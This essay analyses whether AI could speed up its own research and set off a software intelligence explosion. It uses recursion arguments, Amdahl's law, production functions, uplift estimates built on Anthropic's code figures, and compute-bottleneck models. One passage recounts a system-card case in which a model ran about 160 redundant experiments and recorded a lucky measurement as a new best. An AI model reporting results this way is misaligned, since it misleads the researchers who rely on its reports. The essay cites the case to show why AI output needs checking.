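Yudkowsky replied to the claim about Moore's law by arguing that one improvement leading to another is not enough to make a strong loop. In *Sustained Strong Recursion* (Yudkowsky, 2008), he imagines a saver who buys a $10,000 bond, spends the $500 it pays each year, and believes he has discovered compound interest. The saver's income has gone up once, and to make it grow exponentially he would have to keep reinvesting what the bonds pay.

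A compiler can optimise its own code, which makes the new version run faster. But the new version still produces the same output, so running it on itself again brings no further gain.

Chip design is a harder case, because the computers engineers use do keep improving. Yudkowsky asked what would happen if Intel's engineers had to use computers from 1998, or could use computers from 2018 without learning how they worked. He guessed that chips would take nineteen months to double in capacity in the first case and seventeen in the second, instead of eighteen.

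In the growth model, that guess implies very weak feedback. Computers that double in power every eighteen months become about a hundred times as powerful in ten years, but under that guess progress speeds up by only 6 per cent. The feedback strength, φ, is then between 0.01 and 0.02, depending on how much researchers duplicate each other's work. Even if r is about 5, as the history of chips suggests, φ × r is at most 0.1, far below the threshold of 1.

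A commenter objected that engineers could not design modern chips on 1998 hardware, because simulating a chip takes too much computing power. Yudkowsky answered that Intel would link many old machines together, and that the extra cost would be small compared with the company's income. He had never worked at Intel and said he was open to correction. The commenter may well have been right that modern chip design needs powerful computers. Even more powerful ones might still not speed it up much, since engineers can depend completely on a tool and spend most of their time on work it doesn't affect.

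Yudkowsky then supposed that the engineers themselves were software running on the chips they designed. If they took eighteen months to double the chips' speed, they would then think twice as fast and need only nine months for the next doubling, then four and a half for the one after. Infinitely many doublings would fit into three years. He did not think this was realistic, and it has the same problem with infinity that Ord found in the power formula. But it shows the difference between engineers who only use computers and engineers who also run on them, as the researchers would in fully automated AI research.

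Today's language models are somewhere between the two. φ × r is a little under 0.6 with the figures that Cunningham and colleagues used, and 0.1 to 0.2 with Naam's much lower estimate. Even Naam's range is at or above the upper end of what Yudkowsky's guess implies for chips. The comparison is rough because Yudkowsky made his guess without data, but it suggests that language models already feed back into their own development more strongly than earlier tools did.

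The American engineer Douglas Engelbart did try to build such a loop. In 1962 he proposed using computers to make people better at intellectual work, including the work of improving computers. As Hanson recounts in *Friendly Teams*, Engelbart's team pioneered networked computers and graphical interfaces, and in 1968 it gave the first public demonstration of the mouse, along with videoconferencing, email and an ancestor of the web. Hanson suggested that this might be an ideal case of tools improving tools. Yet the team never got far ahead of everyone else, and Engelbart's ideas spread over decades, largely through other people's work. Yudkowsky argued that this was because better tools did not speed up the team's work on the next ones enough.

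### How much of the job the tool takes over

Replacing human work does not by itself set AI apart from earlier tools, because compilers did that too. Programmers who use a compiler no longer translate their programs into machine code by hand. They moved on to work that the compiler couldn't do, and progress then depended on how fast they could do that work.

In the AI Podcast interview *Scientific Progress is Not Exponential*, the AI researcher François Chollet argues that this usually happens to systems that improve themselves. He accepts that self-improvement is real, but says that no system exists in isolation, so improving one part makes another the bottleneck. Chollet had already argued in a 2017 essay that an intelligence explosion was implausible. A commenter under the Copilot post made a similar point using Amdahl's law, a rule from computer engineering. The commenter argued that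 people are slower than machines, so a process that needs both can't go faster than its human part.

Brooks argued that a tool could make programmers ten times as productive by removing accidental work only if that work still took up more than nine-tenths of their effort, and he doubted that it did. He also doubted that AI would change this, because the hard part of building software is "deciding what one wants to say, not saying it".

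Whether his rule applies to language models depends on which kind of difficulty they remove. *Let's talk about LLMs*, an essay from April 2026, compares them with what Brooks called automatic programming, in which a machine generates a program from a statement of the problem. Brooks quoted the computer scientist David Parnas, who thought the term had always been a euphemism for programming in a higher-level language than was then available. On this view, a person who describes a program to Claude in English is still programming and still has to decide what the program should do.

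That was a reasonable description of tools that completed a line of code at a time. It fits less well when a model takes a vague request, chooses a design, writes the program, tests it and changes the design when the tests fail. A compiler can't do this, because the programmer must already have made every important decision. Models now complete research and engineering tasks that would take an AI company's staff days, and such tasks must include at least some of the work Brooks called essential.

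Chollet's bottleneck argument doesn't depend on Brooks's distinction, however. If models took over all programming, including design, AI researchers would still have to choose experiments, wait for them to run and interpret the results. If AI R&D were fully automated, progress would no longer have to wait for people. No earlier programming tool came close to that, because each left people with plenty to do. How much partial automation speeds up progress depends on how much work is left for people.

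### Bigger, broader and still growing

In a footnote to her essay for Planned Obsolescence, Cotra asks why it would matter if language models were just another tool that makes researchers more productive. She answers that models could bring bigger and broader gains than other tools, and that these gains could "keep increasing massively with each jump in scale".

As of 2026, the gains from Claude are not obviously larger than those from earlier programming tools. Brooks reported a fivefold improvement from high-level languages such as FORTRAN. Anthropic's engineers reported a fourfold improvement from Claude, and the engineers' figure is probably too high.

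The case that language models bring broader gains is stronger. A search engine finds things people have already written, and a compiler translates code. A language model can do both jobs imperfectly, and it can also draft experiments, read papers and look for the cause of a crash. Because it covers more of the work, less is left to become the next bottleneck.

The claim that the gains keep growing is probably the most important part of Cotra's answer. Brooks thought programming languages were improving more and more slowly, and that software productivity would never double every two years as computer hardware did. Ho's best guess is that AI software becomes about ten times as efficient every year. The two measures are not directly comparable, because a model that needs a tenth of the compute doesn't make its users ten times as productive. But people who use language models can expect a noticeably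 better one within months, whereas a programmer who had moved to a high-level language by 1970 had no reason to expect a much better kind of language the next year.

A "jump in scale" means a larger model trained with more compute, which laboratories get by spending money on chips. Gains from scale could make researchers more productive and bring human-level AI sooner, but they don't show that better software alone would keep the process going.

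The best-known defence of the comparison with older technologies is *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), by the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor. Even if AI helps to improve itself, they expect it to transform the world at about the speed of electricity or the internet, because organisations adopt new technology slowly and progress runs into physical limits. Factory owners, for example, took decades to benefit much from electric motors because they first had to reorganise their factories around them. Narayanan and Kapoor also reject the picture of AI overtaking human intelligence. They argue that people have always extended their abilities with tools, so AI should be compared with people who are using AI.

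Slow adoption is a good reason to expect AI to take a long time to change hospitals, courts and building sites, but a much weaker reason to doubt a software loop. Only a few companies need to adopt the tool for the loop to work, and they build it and can use it before anyone else. BITNET also spread unevenly. According to Ding and colleagues, nearly all of the top 25 research universities joined within about five years, but only half of those outside the top 50 had joined by 1990.

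The argument about people who use AI is more relevant to the loop. As long as people and models together do better research than models alone, people remain part of the process and can slow it down. But they might contribute so little that research would go faster without waiting for them. In chess, for instance, a strong program now gains little or nothing from a human partner.

### Gains that disappear into the trend

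The analogy is strongest as a warning about forecasts. Forecasters often extend a past trend in AI capabilities, then add an extra gain for the help AI will give researchers. But researchers' tools were already improving while the trend formed, through faster computers, better programming languages, better search engines and, more recently, AI assistants. The trend therefore already includes some of that help, and adding it again counts it twice.

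A made-up example shows how large gains can be hidden in this way. Suppose that the number of researchers in a field grows by 30 per cent a year, and that better tools make each of them 10 per cent more productive each year. Research effort then grows by 43 per cent a year. If r is 1.2, software efficiency eventually grows at a steady rate of about 54 per cent a year. After a decade, tools have made each researcher 2.6 times as productive, but a chart of software efficiency shows only a steady trend.

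If the tools stopped improving, growth would eventually slow to about 37 per cent a year. If they began to add 40 per cent a year instead of 10, growth would eventually rise to about 105 per cent. So the trend already includes help from tools that grows at its past rate, but not any future increase in that rate. A forecaster who expects AI to raise growth above the trend has to argue that its help is growing faster than that of earlier tools did.

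A steady trend is also compatible with AI having helped very little so far. If AI has sped up progress by only a few per cent, the effect is too small to see in noisy data. Sceptics can therefore point out that years of better tools have not changed the trend, while people who expect an intelligence explosion can reply that AI has only just begun to contribute.

Chip design shows how tools can give engineers more and more help without making progress any faster. *The Curve of Capability*, a forum post from 2010, points out that engineers use each generation of computers to design the next, but that each new generation takes twice as much computing power to design in the same time. If computers also become twice as powerful, the engineers finish no sooner, though without the new computers they would take longer.

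Better tools are another reason to suspect that the historical estimates of r are too high. For its early estimates, Epoch measured research effort by counting researchers, which misses any increase in each researcher's productivity. In the made-up example, someone who counted only researchers would estimate r at about 1.6 instead of 1.2. The size of the real error is unknown, but counting papers, as Ho and Whitfill did, should reduce it because more productive researchers usually publish more.

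### What the internet gave to language models

The internet, which the sceptic treats only as a tool for programmers, also gave developers most of the text and code from which language models learned. *Why Copilot Accelerates Timelines* reports that GitHub, a site where programmers store and share their work, held about 50 billion tokens of Python code after duplicates were removed. For comparison, OpenAI trained GPT-3, its large language model of 2020, on about 300 billion tokens.

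Models later learned to program from the documentation, shared code and answered questions that made programmers faster in the first step of the argument. The people who wrote this material were mostly trying to help other programmers, and probably few expected it to become training data. The internet also made it easier for researchers to work together and build on each other's published code, although the BITNET studies can't show how much this helped AI in particular.

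So the internet probably made AI researchers faster (claim a) and brought human-level AI closer (claim b), without starting the loop in claim (c). Nobody knows how many years closer. Without the web, developers might have scanned more books or paid people to write examples, and a lack of compute might have held them back for much of the period anyway.

A sceptic therefore can't infer from the absence of runaway growth that a new tool will leave AI timelines unchanged. But the internet is also a weak precedent for the other side, because its largest contribution took decades to arrive and came from a stock of human writing that developers can't discover again. The Copilot post already listed the shortage of code as a reason progress might level off. Developers now also use models to make training data, including the practice environments described earlier. If that data proves as useful as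 human writing, better models could produce better training data for their successors, a form of feedback that compilers and search engines lacked.

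## If coding becomes many times faster, how much faster does research become?

Most of the direct evidence that language models speed up AI R&D is about code. According to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, Claude wrote more than 80 per cent of the code that the company was merging into its shared codebase in May 2026, up from the low single digits before Anthropic released its coding agent, Claude Code, in February 2025. That shift led to the eightfold rise in code per person that Kwa's worked example started from.

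Anthropic warns that the eightfold figure almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity, because it measures the number of lines of code, not their quality. Even if every new line were as useful as the old ones, research would not go eight times as fast, because researchers also do work other than coding. How much faster it goes depends on what they do with the time they save.

### If the mix of work stays the same

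Amdahl's law, the rule from computer engineering that a commenter applied to Copilot, gives the speed-up of a whole job when only part of it gets faster:

speed-up of the whole job = 1 / ((1 − p) + p/s)

Here p is the share of time that the faster part used to take, and s is how many times faster it has become. Suppose a researcher works 40 hours a week, 20 of them on code. If coding becomes eight times as fast, those 20 hours shrink to two and a half, so a week's work takes 22.5 hours and she can do about 1.8 times as much as before. Even if coding becomes instant, her other work still takes 20 hours, so her output at most doubles. If coding had taken four-fifths of her time, her output could rise at most fivefold, and if it had taken a quarter, at most 1.33 times.

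This calculation assumes that every project needs the same amount of code and the same amount of other work. If so, researchers who used to spend half their time coding could finish at most twice as many projects, and write at most twice as much code, however fast their tools became. To write eight times as much, they would have had to spend at least seven-eighths of their time coding before the tools sped up. Unless the new code is much longer for the same purpose, Anthropic's staff must have changed the mix of coding and other work in their projects.

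### If researchers can change the mix

The researcher in the earlier example spent a day writing code to test one filter for repetitive web pages. With a fast coding agent, she might also write four variants of the filter and a tool that displays the pages each one removes. None of these extras is as useful as the first filter, but each takes her only a few minutes.

Economists describe such choices with a production function, a formula that turns quantities of inputs into a quantity of output. The simplest one in common use is the Cobb-Douglas function:

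Y = C^β × N^(1−β)

Y is research output, C is the amount of code, N is the amount of other work, and β is the share of time that researchers spent on code before AI. If β is 0.5, doubling the code raises output by about 41 per cent, and a hundred times as much code raises it tenfold. Each additional unit of code raises output by less than the last, but output can keep growing without limit. Under this formula, researchers do best if they keep spending the same share of their time on code, however fast coding becomes.

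A more general formula, the constant elasticity of substitution or CES function, covers both the fixed mix and Cobb-Douglas:

Y = [β × C^ρ + (1−β) × N^ρ]^(1/ρ), where ρ = (σ − 1)/σ

The new quantity, σ (sigma), is the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily researchers can use more code in place of other work. If code becomes 1 per cent cheaper relative to other work, they increase the ratio of code to other work by about σ per cent. When σ is 0, extra code is useless on its own, like a left shoe without a right one. When σ is 1, the formula reduces to Cobb-Douglas. When σ is very high, code and other work can easily replace each other, like butter and margarine.

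Suppose AI multiplies the code a researcher can write in an hour by g, does nothing for the rest of the job, and leaves her free to divide her time in the best way. Researcher uplift is then:

U = [β × g^(σ−1) + (1−β)]^(1/(σ−1))

Setting σ to 0 gives Amdahl's law. If β is 0.5 and coding becomes eight times as fast, the uplift is 1.8 when σ is 0, 2.2 when it is 0.5, 2.8 when it is 1 and 4.5 when it is 2. Nobody knows σ for AI research, so the task speed-up on coding is a poor guide to researcher uplift.

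### What eight times as much code implies

Kwa got around this problem by noting that Anthropic's figure, the amount of code each person produces, depends on how many hours people spend coding as well as how fast they code. In the model, the hours they choose show how much the extra code is worth to them.

If code is a poor substitute for other work, researchers respond to faster coding by spending less time on it and more on other work. To produce eight times as much code, they would then need AI to make each hour of coding enormously more productive. If code is a good substitute, they spend most of the week coding, so a much smaller gain per hour is enough. The table gives some of Kwa's results, all for an eightfold rise in code and a β of 0.5.

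| Elasticity of substitution (σ) | Task speed-up on coding | Share of time now spent coding | Researcher uplift |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | about 114 | 3.5% | 2.56 |
| 0.5 | 23.3 | 17% | 2.75 |
| 1 (Cobb-Douglas) | 8.0 | 50% | 2.83 |
| 2 | 4.8 | 83% | 2.91 |
| 3 | 4.2 | 95% | 3.07 |

Between the second and fourth rows, the task speed-up changes almost fivefold, but researcher uplift stays within 3 per cent of 2.83. This is partly luck, because the two effects cancel almost exactly when the rise in code is close to e², or about 7.4, and the figure here was 8. If each person produced twenty times as much code, the same range of σ would give an uplift of anywhere from 3.4 to 6.

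Kwa rules out values of σ below 0.5 because it is hard to believe that AI makes coding more than 23 times as fast or that Anthropic's staff spend less than 17 per cent of their time on it. METR's (2026) analysis of coding-agent transcripts also suggests that the speed-up is less than 23 times. For seven of METR's technical staff in January 2026, the estimated time savings on tasks done with Claude Code ranged from about 1.5 to 13 times. The models have improved since then, but people tend to use an agent for the tasks it does well, so the speed-up on all their coding was probably lower.

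The result depends much more on β, the share of a researcher's time that coding used to take. Under Cobb-Douglas the uplift is 8^β, which is 1.9 if that share was 30 per cent and 4.3 if it was 70 per cent. The uplift is above 2 only if the share was more than a third. Kwa set β to a half because that was roughly the median of what colleagues and others thought reasonable, but is substantially uncertain about it.

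*Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) recommends that AI companies track how researchers divide their time. Anthropic's figures from before 2025 would give β, and its current figures would narrow down σ, because a σ of 0.5 implies a very different division of researchers' time from a σ of 2.

### Longer code, trivial code and wasted time

AI probably speeds up routine code, such as a script to draw a chart, much more than code that could ruin an expensive training run, but the calculation so far treats every line the same. Kwa therefore splits code into low-stakes and high-stakes work and assumes a far smaller speed-up for high-stakes work. If each took half of coding time before AI, an eightfold rise in lines of code means low-stakes work becomes about 23 times as fast and high-stakes work about 2.8 times as fast. Researcher uplift then falls to 2.5. Other plausible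 splits give between 2.3 and 2.7.

A more serious worry is that AI may pad code. In METR's 2025 trial with open-source programmers, changes made with AI were about 1.83 times as long, but that estimate comes from ten people and has a 95 per cent interval of 1.22 to 2.57. Dividing 8 by 1.83 leaves 4.4 times as much real code, for which Kwa's model with two kinds of code gives an uplift of about 1.8 to 2.1.

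Kwa doubts that the padding is much worse than that. Code per person at Anthropic was 2.5 times its old level in the last quarter of 2025, 5.8 times in the first quarter of 2026 and 8 times in the second. Models must already have been writing most of the code when it was at 2.5 times, so the rise since then can't come mainly from replacing human code with longer model code, unless newer models' code is much more padded than older models' code. It might be, if engineers no longer have time to read it and cut it down.

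Some of the new code also does things that nobody would have bothered with before. Staff at METR have used AI to make a web page for watching long-running agents, chart how the tasks in a project depend on each other, and redo all of a project's statistics for a single check. If people choose sensibly, such code will still be worth at least the time it takes to produce. When AI cuts a 25-hour job to one hour, the result need only be worth an hour of other work, or 4 per cent of the time the job would once have taken.

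Other new code is valuable but has little to do with research. Anthropic reports that in April 2026 Claude made more than 800 fixes that cut one class of errors in its service for developers by a factor of a thousand. The engineer in charge thought the work would have taken a person four years. The fixes presumably helped customers, but they probably did little to improve the next model. The eightfold figure covers everyone who contributes code, including people who work on products, so the gain for researchers alone could be larger or smaller.

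People may also choose badly how much time to spend on code. Writing code with an agent can be fun, and programmers in METR's trial thought AI had made them faster when it had made them slower. This matters a lot because the model uses the time people spend on code to estimate its value. Kwa reasons that researchers would not produce so much code unless it were useful. Someone who already doubts that code can replace thinking will conclude from the same figure that much of the code is a waste of time.

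Nate Rush, one of the METR colleagues who disagree with Kwa, accepts that an uplift of 2 is plausible for a single researcher but objects to concluding so much from one metric. Rush points out that if AI code is 1.5 times as long and about half of it has very little value, Anthropic has only about 2.5 times as much real code. Under Cobb-Douglas, that would be an uplift of about 1.6.

The estimate may also be too low. If AI made the rest of the job 1.3 times as fast, the Cobb-Douglas estimate would rise from 2.8 to 3.2. In March 2026 Anthropic asked 130 people from its research teams how much more they produced with Claude Mythos Preview, then its newest model, than they would have without any AI. It asked only about projects they would have taken on anyway, which should exclude trivial extra work. The median answer was about 4. For that to be right, the half of the job that isn't coding would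 have to go twice as fast too. Anthropic thinks the true figure was somewhat lower, and people in METR's wider survey estimated that their work that month was only about twice as valuable as it would have been without AI.

Kwa's central estimate is about 2.5, and "probably over 2". That is reasonable, but Rush's assumptions are not extreme, so a range of roughly 1.5 to 3 seems to summarize the evidence from code more fairly. The effect on AI progress would be smaller, because progress also depends on compute.

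### Choosing questions and trusting answers

AI also helps with parts of research other than coding, as Chan and colleagues describe in their paper on measuring automation. Models can draw charts and look for patterns across experiments, and in one early test they sometimes beat experts at predicting which of two ideas would do better on a benchmark. We have little evidence on how well they monitor large training runs, which people manage with rules of thumb, stepping in as problems appear.

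At Anthropic, Claude can usually find a method and carry it out when someone gives it a goal. People are still better at judging which problems matter, which results to trust and when to give up on an approach. In an April 2026 passage that Kwa quotes, Anthropic described the acceleration as "concentrated in engineering execution rather than research judgment".

The system card for Claude Mythos Preview, a report on the model's abilities and risks from the same month, gives an example of poor judgement. Anthropic had asked the model to make a program run faster. After it ran out of real improvements, the model ran about 160 more experiments, most of them on identical code, and recorded a lucky measurement as a new best. That result would have misled a researcher who didn't check it, and faster coding only produces more such results to check.

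Staff also made several early claims that the model had produced a major research contribution by itself. When Anthropic investigated, it found the contributions were real but smaller than first thought, or different. In some cases, the model had reliably carried out a plan that a person had specified. That is useful, but it leaves research limited by people's ideas. But Anthropic says its employees now come up with far more ideas, tools and projects than they can pursue, so perhaps research is limited most by the ability to tell which ones are good.

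Faster coding can even create more work in the rest of the job. Someone who used to spend two hours a week reviewing colleagues' code would need sixteen to review eight times as much with the same care. Anthropic says that human code review has become a bottleneck, which it calls a sign of Amdahl's law. It responded by automating part of the review. In a test on past changes, an automated reviewer would have caught about a third of the bugs behind earlier failures of the claude.ai website. Amdahl's law and the CES formula don't account for the added work, because both treat the part of the job that AI doesn't speed up as fixed.

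### When one weak task spoils the rest

Economists have recently begun to model how the tasks within a job affect one another. *O-Ring Automation* (Gans and Goldfarb, 2026) starts from a theory named after the rubber seal whose failure destroyed the space shuttle Challenger. In an O-ring job, the quality of the output is the product of the qualities of all the tasks, so one very bad task ruins the output. AI experiments are somewhat like this, because good code is useless if the experiment tests the wrong thing.

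In *How Will AI-driven Automation Actually Affect Jobs?*, Imas models a worker who divides h hours equally among n tasks. The quality of each task is proportional to the time spent on it. If machines take over k of the tasks, each remaining task gets h/(n − k) hours instead of h/n, and its quality rises. Gans, in *The Last Ten Per Cent*, calls this the focus mechanism.

Suppose a researcher spends ten hours a week on each of four tasks, each done at quality 1, and the value of her output is the product of the four qualities. If AI takes over two of the tasks and does them as well as she did, she can spend 20 hours on each of the other two. This doubles their quality, so her output is worth 1 × 1 × 2 × 2, or four times as much. If AI did its two tasks only half as well as she had, her output would be worth 0.5 × 0.5 × 2 × 2, or 1, the same as before.

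A fourfold gain from automating half a job is twice what Amdahl's law allows, but it assumes that doubling the time spent on each remaining task makes the result twice as good. That is unlikely for a task such as choosing an experiment. If doubling the time improved each remaining task by only 20 per cent, the total gain would be 44 per cent. The focus mechanism is a good reason to expect time saved on coding to improve the rest of the research, but it is much weaker support for any particular estimate of the gain.

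The speedup also depends on where the automated tasks fall in the work. *Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work* (Demirer, Horton and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a data scientist who defines a question, finds the data, builds an analysis, drafts a report and presents it. If AI only drafts the report, a person has to check the draft, but if AI also finds the data and builds the analysis, the person can still check only the final report. However, a longer chain of automated steps can go wrong in more places.

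Suppose, for illustration, that each of the three middle steps takes eight hours by hand, a check takes two hours, and AI starts again whenever a check fails. If AI gets each step right half the time, checking every step separately takes 12 hours on average. Checking only after all three takes 16, because they all succeed together only one time in eight. If AI gets each step right nine times in ten, separate checks take nearly seven hours and checking only at the end takes less than three. So as models become more reliable, it eventually becomes faster to skip the checks in between.

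People may therefore hand AI a step that they do better themselves, because it lies between two steps that AI does well. Gains also come unevenly. Demirer and colleagues show that improvements in a model may save little time while the best division of work stays the same, and then a lot once longer chains become worthwhile. Gans and Goldfarb reach a similar conclusion for a different reason. Automating one task changes the value of automating the others, so it can make sense to automate several at once even if the machines have been improving smoothly.

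The data fit this picture, though they come from business in general rather than AI laboratories. Demirer and colleagues combined records of how people use Claude with lists of the steps in various jobs and business processes. The steps AI performed were next to each other far more often than expected by chance. When similar steps appeared in different workflows, AI was more likely to do a step if it also did the neighbouring steps. A language model ordered the steps for most occupations, but the results also held for business processes that practitioners had put in order.

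In AI R&D, the steps that models do well are mostly consecutive: writing the code for an experiment, running it, fixing crashes and plotting the results. People choose the experiment beforehand and decide what to believe afterwards. If models become reliable enough to do all the steps in between unchecked, researcher uplift could rise quickly from one model to the next, even though people would still do the first and last steps. The example of the 160 repeated experiments suggests why laboratories might hesitate to leave the models' work unchecked. The error was in how the model reported its measurements, and someone who looked only at the final figure would have missed it.

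## Would limited computing power or slow training runs stop the loop?

Researchers can rarely tell by reasoning alone whether a new training method will work, so they have to test it, and each test occupies chips for hours, days or weeks. Such tests take up most research compute. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that in 2024 OpenAI used only 10 per cent of its R&D compute for final training runs and the rest for experiments and other training that did not feed directly into a public product.

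Suppose a laboratory has enough chips for 20 experiments a week, and its ten researchers propose two each. If AI lets each of them propose four, half of the 40 proposals have to wait. The laboratory gains by running the best 20, but it doesn't learn twice as much. Artificial researchers would also need chips for their experiments, and running the researchers would leave fewer chips for experiments. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute spent on running AI for internal coding had grown a hundredfold in six months. Cunningham and colleagues think running AI this way is probably still a small expense compared with salaries and experiments.

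### From researcher uplift to overall speed-up

The simplest way to include compute is to treat research effort as a mixture of two inputs:

research effort = labour^a × compute^(1−a)

Ryan Greenblatt roughly estimates the exponent a, the weight of labour, at 0.55. Kwa uses this estimate to convert a researcher uplift of 2.83 into an overall speed-up of 1.77. Doubling the pace of AI progress would take a researcher uplift of 3.52, which Kwa thinks would basically require AI to do more than 90 per cent of the coding. This may explain why Anthropic said in April 2026 that AI was "well short of" doubling its overall pace of progress, although its research staff thought they were producing about four times as much.

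Extra chips also raise research effort. Kwa assumes compute currently triples each year, and each tripling multiplies effort by 3^0.45, or about 1.6. If compute grew eightfold in two years while researcher uplift reached 3.52, effort would be about five times what it would be with today's chips and no AI. Some of that increase would only make up for ideas getting harder to find.

A software intelligence explosion has to happen without extra chips. If AI does all the research and its software becomes twice as efficient, the laboratory can run twice as many AI researchers. With a labour weight (a) of 0.55, research effort then rises only by a factor of 2^0.55, or about 1.46. The feedback strength is 0.55 instead of 1, so progress accelerates only if r is above 1/0.55, or about 1.8. Ho and Whitfill's central estimates of r, from 1.2 to 1.9, are mostly below that. They also cut those estimates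 to a third to allow for fixed compute, which is equivalent to setting a to one-third and raises the threshold to 3. The threshold is therefore only as reliable as the guess about a, and would be about 1.4 if a were 0.7.

### If better software makes experiments cheaper

The calculation so far assumes that a fixed stock of chips can run a fixed number of experiments. But if a new method halves the compute needed to reach a given level of capability, the laboratory can run twice as many experiments at that level. Both inputs then grow in proportion to software efficiency, A, so research effort is proportional to A^0.55 × A^0.45, which equals A, and the original condition, r above 1, applies again. In their Forethought paper, Eth and Davidson give the example that if researchers could train a system the size of GPT-3 on a laptop, anyone with a laptop could run experiments of that size.

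Sceptics argue that useful experiments have to grow with the largest training runs. Suppose a laboratory has enough compute for 100 experiments, each using 1 per cent as much as its largest run. When its software improves, the experiments and the largest run both produce more capable models, but the laboratory can still run only 100 experiments, and the threshold for r stays at 1.8.

In an intermediate case, where doubling software efficiency cut the computing power needed for a useful experiment by about 30 per cent instead of half, the feedback strength would be 0.775 and the threshold about 1.3. Many estimates of r lie between 1 and 1.8, which is why so much of the disagreement is about how much researchers can learn from small experiments.

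Researchers might have to rely on very small experiments. If they kept testing ideas at today's level of capability until software was 360 times as efficient, as in GovAI's tenfold acceleration, a test that now takes 1 per cent of the largest run's compute would take about 1/36,000 of it.

According to Eth and Davidson, OpenAI found that certain properties of GPT-4 were highly predictable from models trained with less than a thousandth of the compute. This is good evidence that developers can predict how a particular design will behave when they enlarge it. Choosing between designs is probably harder, because the design that does best in a small test may not do best in a large one.

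*How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?* (Josephson, 2025), a guest article for Epoch AI, describes research suggesting that limited computing power is a serious problem for the loop. A team at the University of Chicago's XLab found, roughly, that the algorithmic improvements that help most at large scale also take the most compute to find and validate. The transformer fits this pattern, because a laboratory that tested it only on small models would have underestimated it.

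GovAI calls the evidence on compute mixed. It notes that small experiments may reveal little about what works at ever larger scales, but that researchers can already extrapolate some results from very small runs and might learn to do it better.

Abundant AI labour could also get more out of each chip. Eth and Davidson suggest that automated researchers could find bugs before an experiment starts, stop it as soon as the result is clear and analyse every result in depth. They could also focus on improvements that need little compute, such as better prompts and better software around the model. These savings would probably be large at first, because people rarely have time to plan every experiment this carefully. But once researchers are using the chips about as well as possible, each new idea will still take more experiments to find than the last.

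### How far could extra labour go?

Under the formula with fixed exponents, progress could become arbitrarily fast with enough researchers, even on a single chip. Under the CES formula from the previous section, if σ, the elasticity of substitution, is below 1, a fixed amount of compute limits the speed of progress however many researchers there are.

Tom Davidson examines this possibility in *Will compute bottlenecks prevent a software intelligence explosion?* (2025). The table uses his assumption that labour and compute start with equal weight. It gives the speed of software progress as a multiple of today's.

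| Elasticity of substitution (σ) | 10 times the labour | 1,000 times the labour | Unlimited labour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 0.67 | 2.3 | 3.8 | 4 |
| 0.83 | 2.8 | 10 | 32 |
| 1 | 3.2 | 32 | no limit |

Epoch AI cited an estimate of 0.7 for the elasticity of substitution between labour and capital in American manufacturing. If AI research were similar, progress could never exceed about six times today's pace. Davidson doubts that factories are a good guide. A washing-machine factory can't learn much by building tiny washing machines. Economists also usually study cases where the ratio of labour to capital varies about twofold, whereas full automation could change it by several orders of magnitude. And the studies measure the effect of more workers, not of cleverer or faster ones.

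Davidson thinks σ for AI research is most likely between 0.83 and 1, partly because he finds it implausible that research with unlimited labour would top out at less than ten times today's speed. On that view, limited compute would hardly slow the early stages of an explosion but could well stop the later ones. He gives a 10 to 40 per cent chance that software alone could raise effective training compute 100,000-fold in under a year. The criticism of the manufacturing studies is convincing, but it is mainly a reason to ignore them, and Davidson's own range rests on intuitions about a situation nobody has observed.

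A commenter under the post argued that history rules out low values of σ. Over the previous 13 years, the compute available for AI experiments had grown by about eight orders of magnitude, while human labour in frontier research had grown by only three or four. If the two were poor substitutes, labour should have become so scarce relative to compute that extra chips were almost worthless, yet companies kept buying them. Davidson accepted this as a strong objection to the simple model, but pointed out that it fails if progress depends on the number of experiments close in size to the largest runs, because those runs have also grown enormously.

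Davidson had already argued in the post that large experiments can't be a serious bottleneck, because the world can now run far fewer of them than ten years ago and algorithmic progress hasn't slowed. Another reader replied that a company spending $100 million on a model instead of $1 million can still use half its training compute for 500 experiments, each using a thousandth of the total. Davidson wasn't confident that the number had fallen inside individual companies. The estimate that OpenAI uses only a tenth of its R&D compute for final training runs also suggests that a leading laboratory can still run many large experiments, so past progress doesn't show that they are unnecessary.

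The commenter also suggested that a company with OpenAI's resources might make progress ten times more slowly if its staff thought ten times more slowly and its best researcher were only as good as OpenAI's median one. The commenter thought it would be a surprising coincidence if better researchers stopped helping at exactly the level of OpenAI's present staff, so faster and cleverer researchers should speed up progress by a similar amount.

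Davidson thought this was probably the strongest argument against a ceiling based on large experiments. But the coincidence is less surprising than it sounds, because a sensible company hires people and buys chips until neither is much scarcer than the other. From that starting point, with σ at 0.5, a tenfold cut in labour makes progress 5.5 times slower, but a tenfold increase makes it only 1.8 times faster. The slow company could therefore be far behind OpenAI even if OpenAI had little to gain from faster staff.

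### What companies' spending shows

*Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (Whitfill and Wu, 2025) tried to estimate σ from the choices of AI companies. If a company can easily use compute in place of researchers, it should buy much more compute per employee when chips become cheaper relative to wages. Whitfill and Wu collected or estimated wages, staff numbers, and the amount and price of compute for OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024, for a total of 27 observations, each covering one company in one year.

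Whitfill and Wu's basic calculation gives a σ of 2.58, which would make labour and compute very good substitutes. In their model, an explosion then requires only that r be above 1. When they replace compute with the number of experiments at the scale of the biggest training runs, σ is −0.10. Negative values are impossible in the model, but this one is statistically indistinguishable from zero, and a σ of zero would mean that extra researchers are useless without extra experiments. With any σ below 1, an explosion could happen only if ideas got easier to find as software improved, which they consider fairly implausible.

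The same spending can support opposite conclusions about whether compute can replace researchers, depending on whether we look at the price of compute or the cost of a large experiment. Compute became much cheaper relative to wages, and companies spent a growing share of their budgets on it, as buyers do when a cheaper product can replace a more expensive one. But the largest training runs grew faster than compute prices fell, so the cost of an experiment on that scale rose faster than wages. On this reading, companies spent a growing share of their budgets on something that was getting more expensive, as buyers do when they can't do without it.

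Neither estimate of σ is reliable enough to settle the question. Whitfill and Wu had no figures for each company's research compute, so they assumed it was always a third of its training compute, based on a news report about OpenAI's spending in 2024. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that OpenAI used nine times as much compute that year for experiments and other unreleased training as for final runs. The two sources may define research differently, and an error of the same size in every year would not affect σ. But if the true ratio changed over time, both estimates of σ could be wrong. The second is especially doubtful because it in effect assumes that the number of large experiments never changed.

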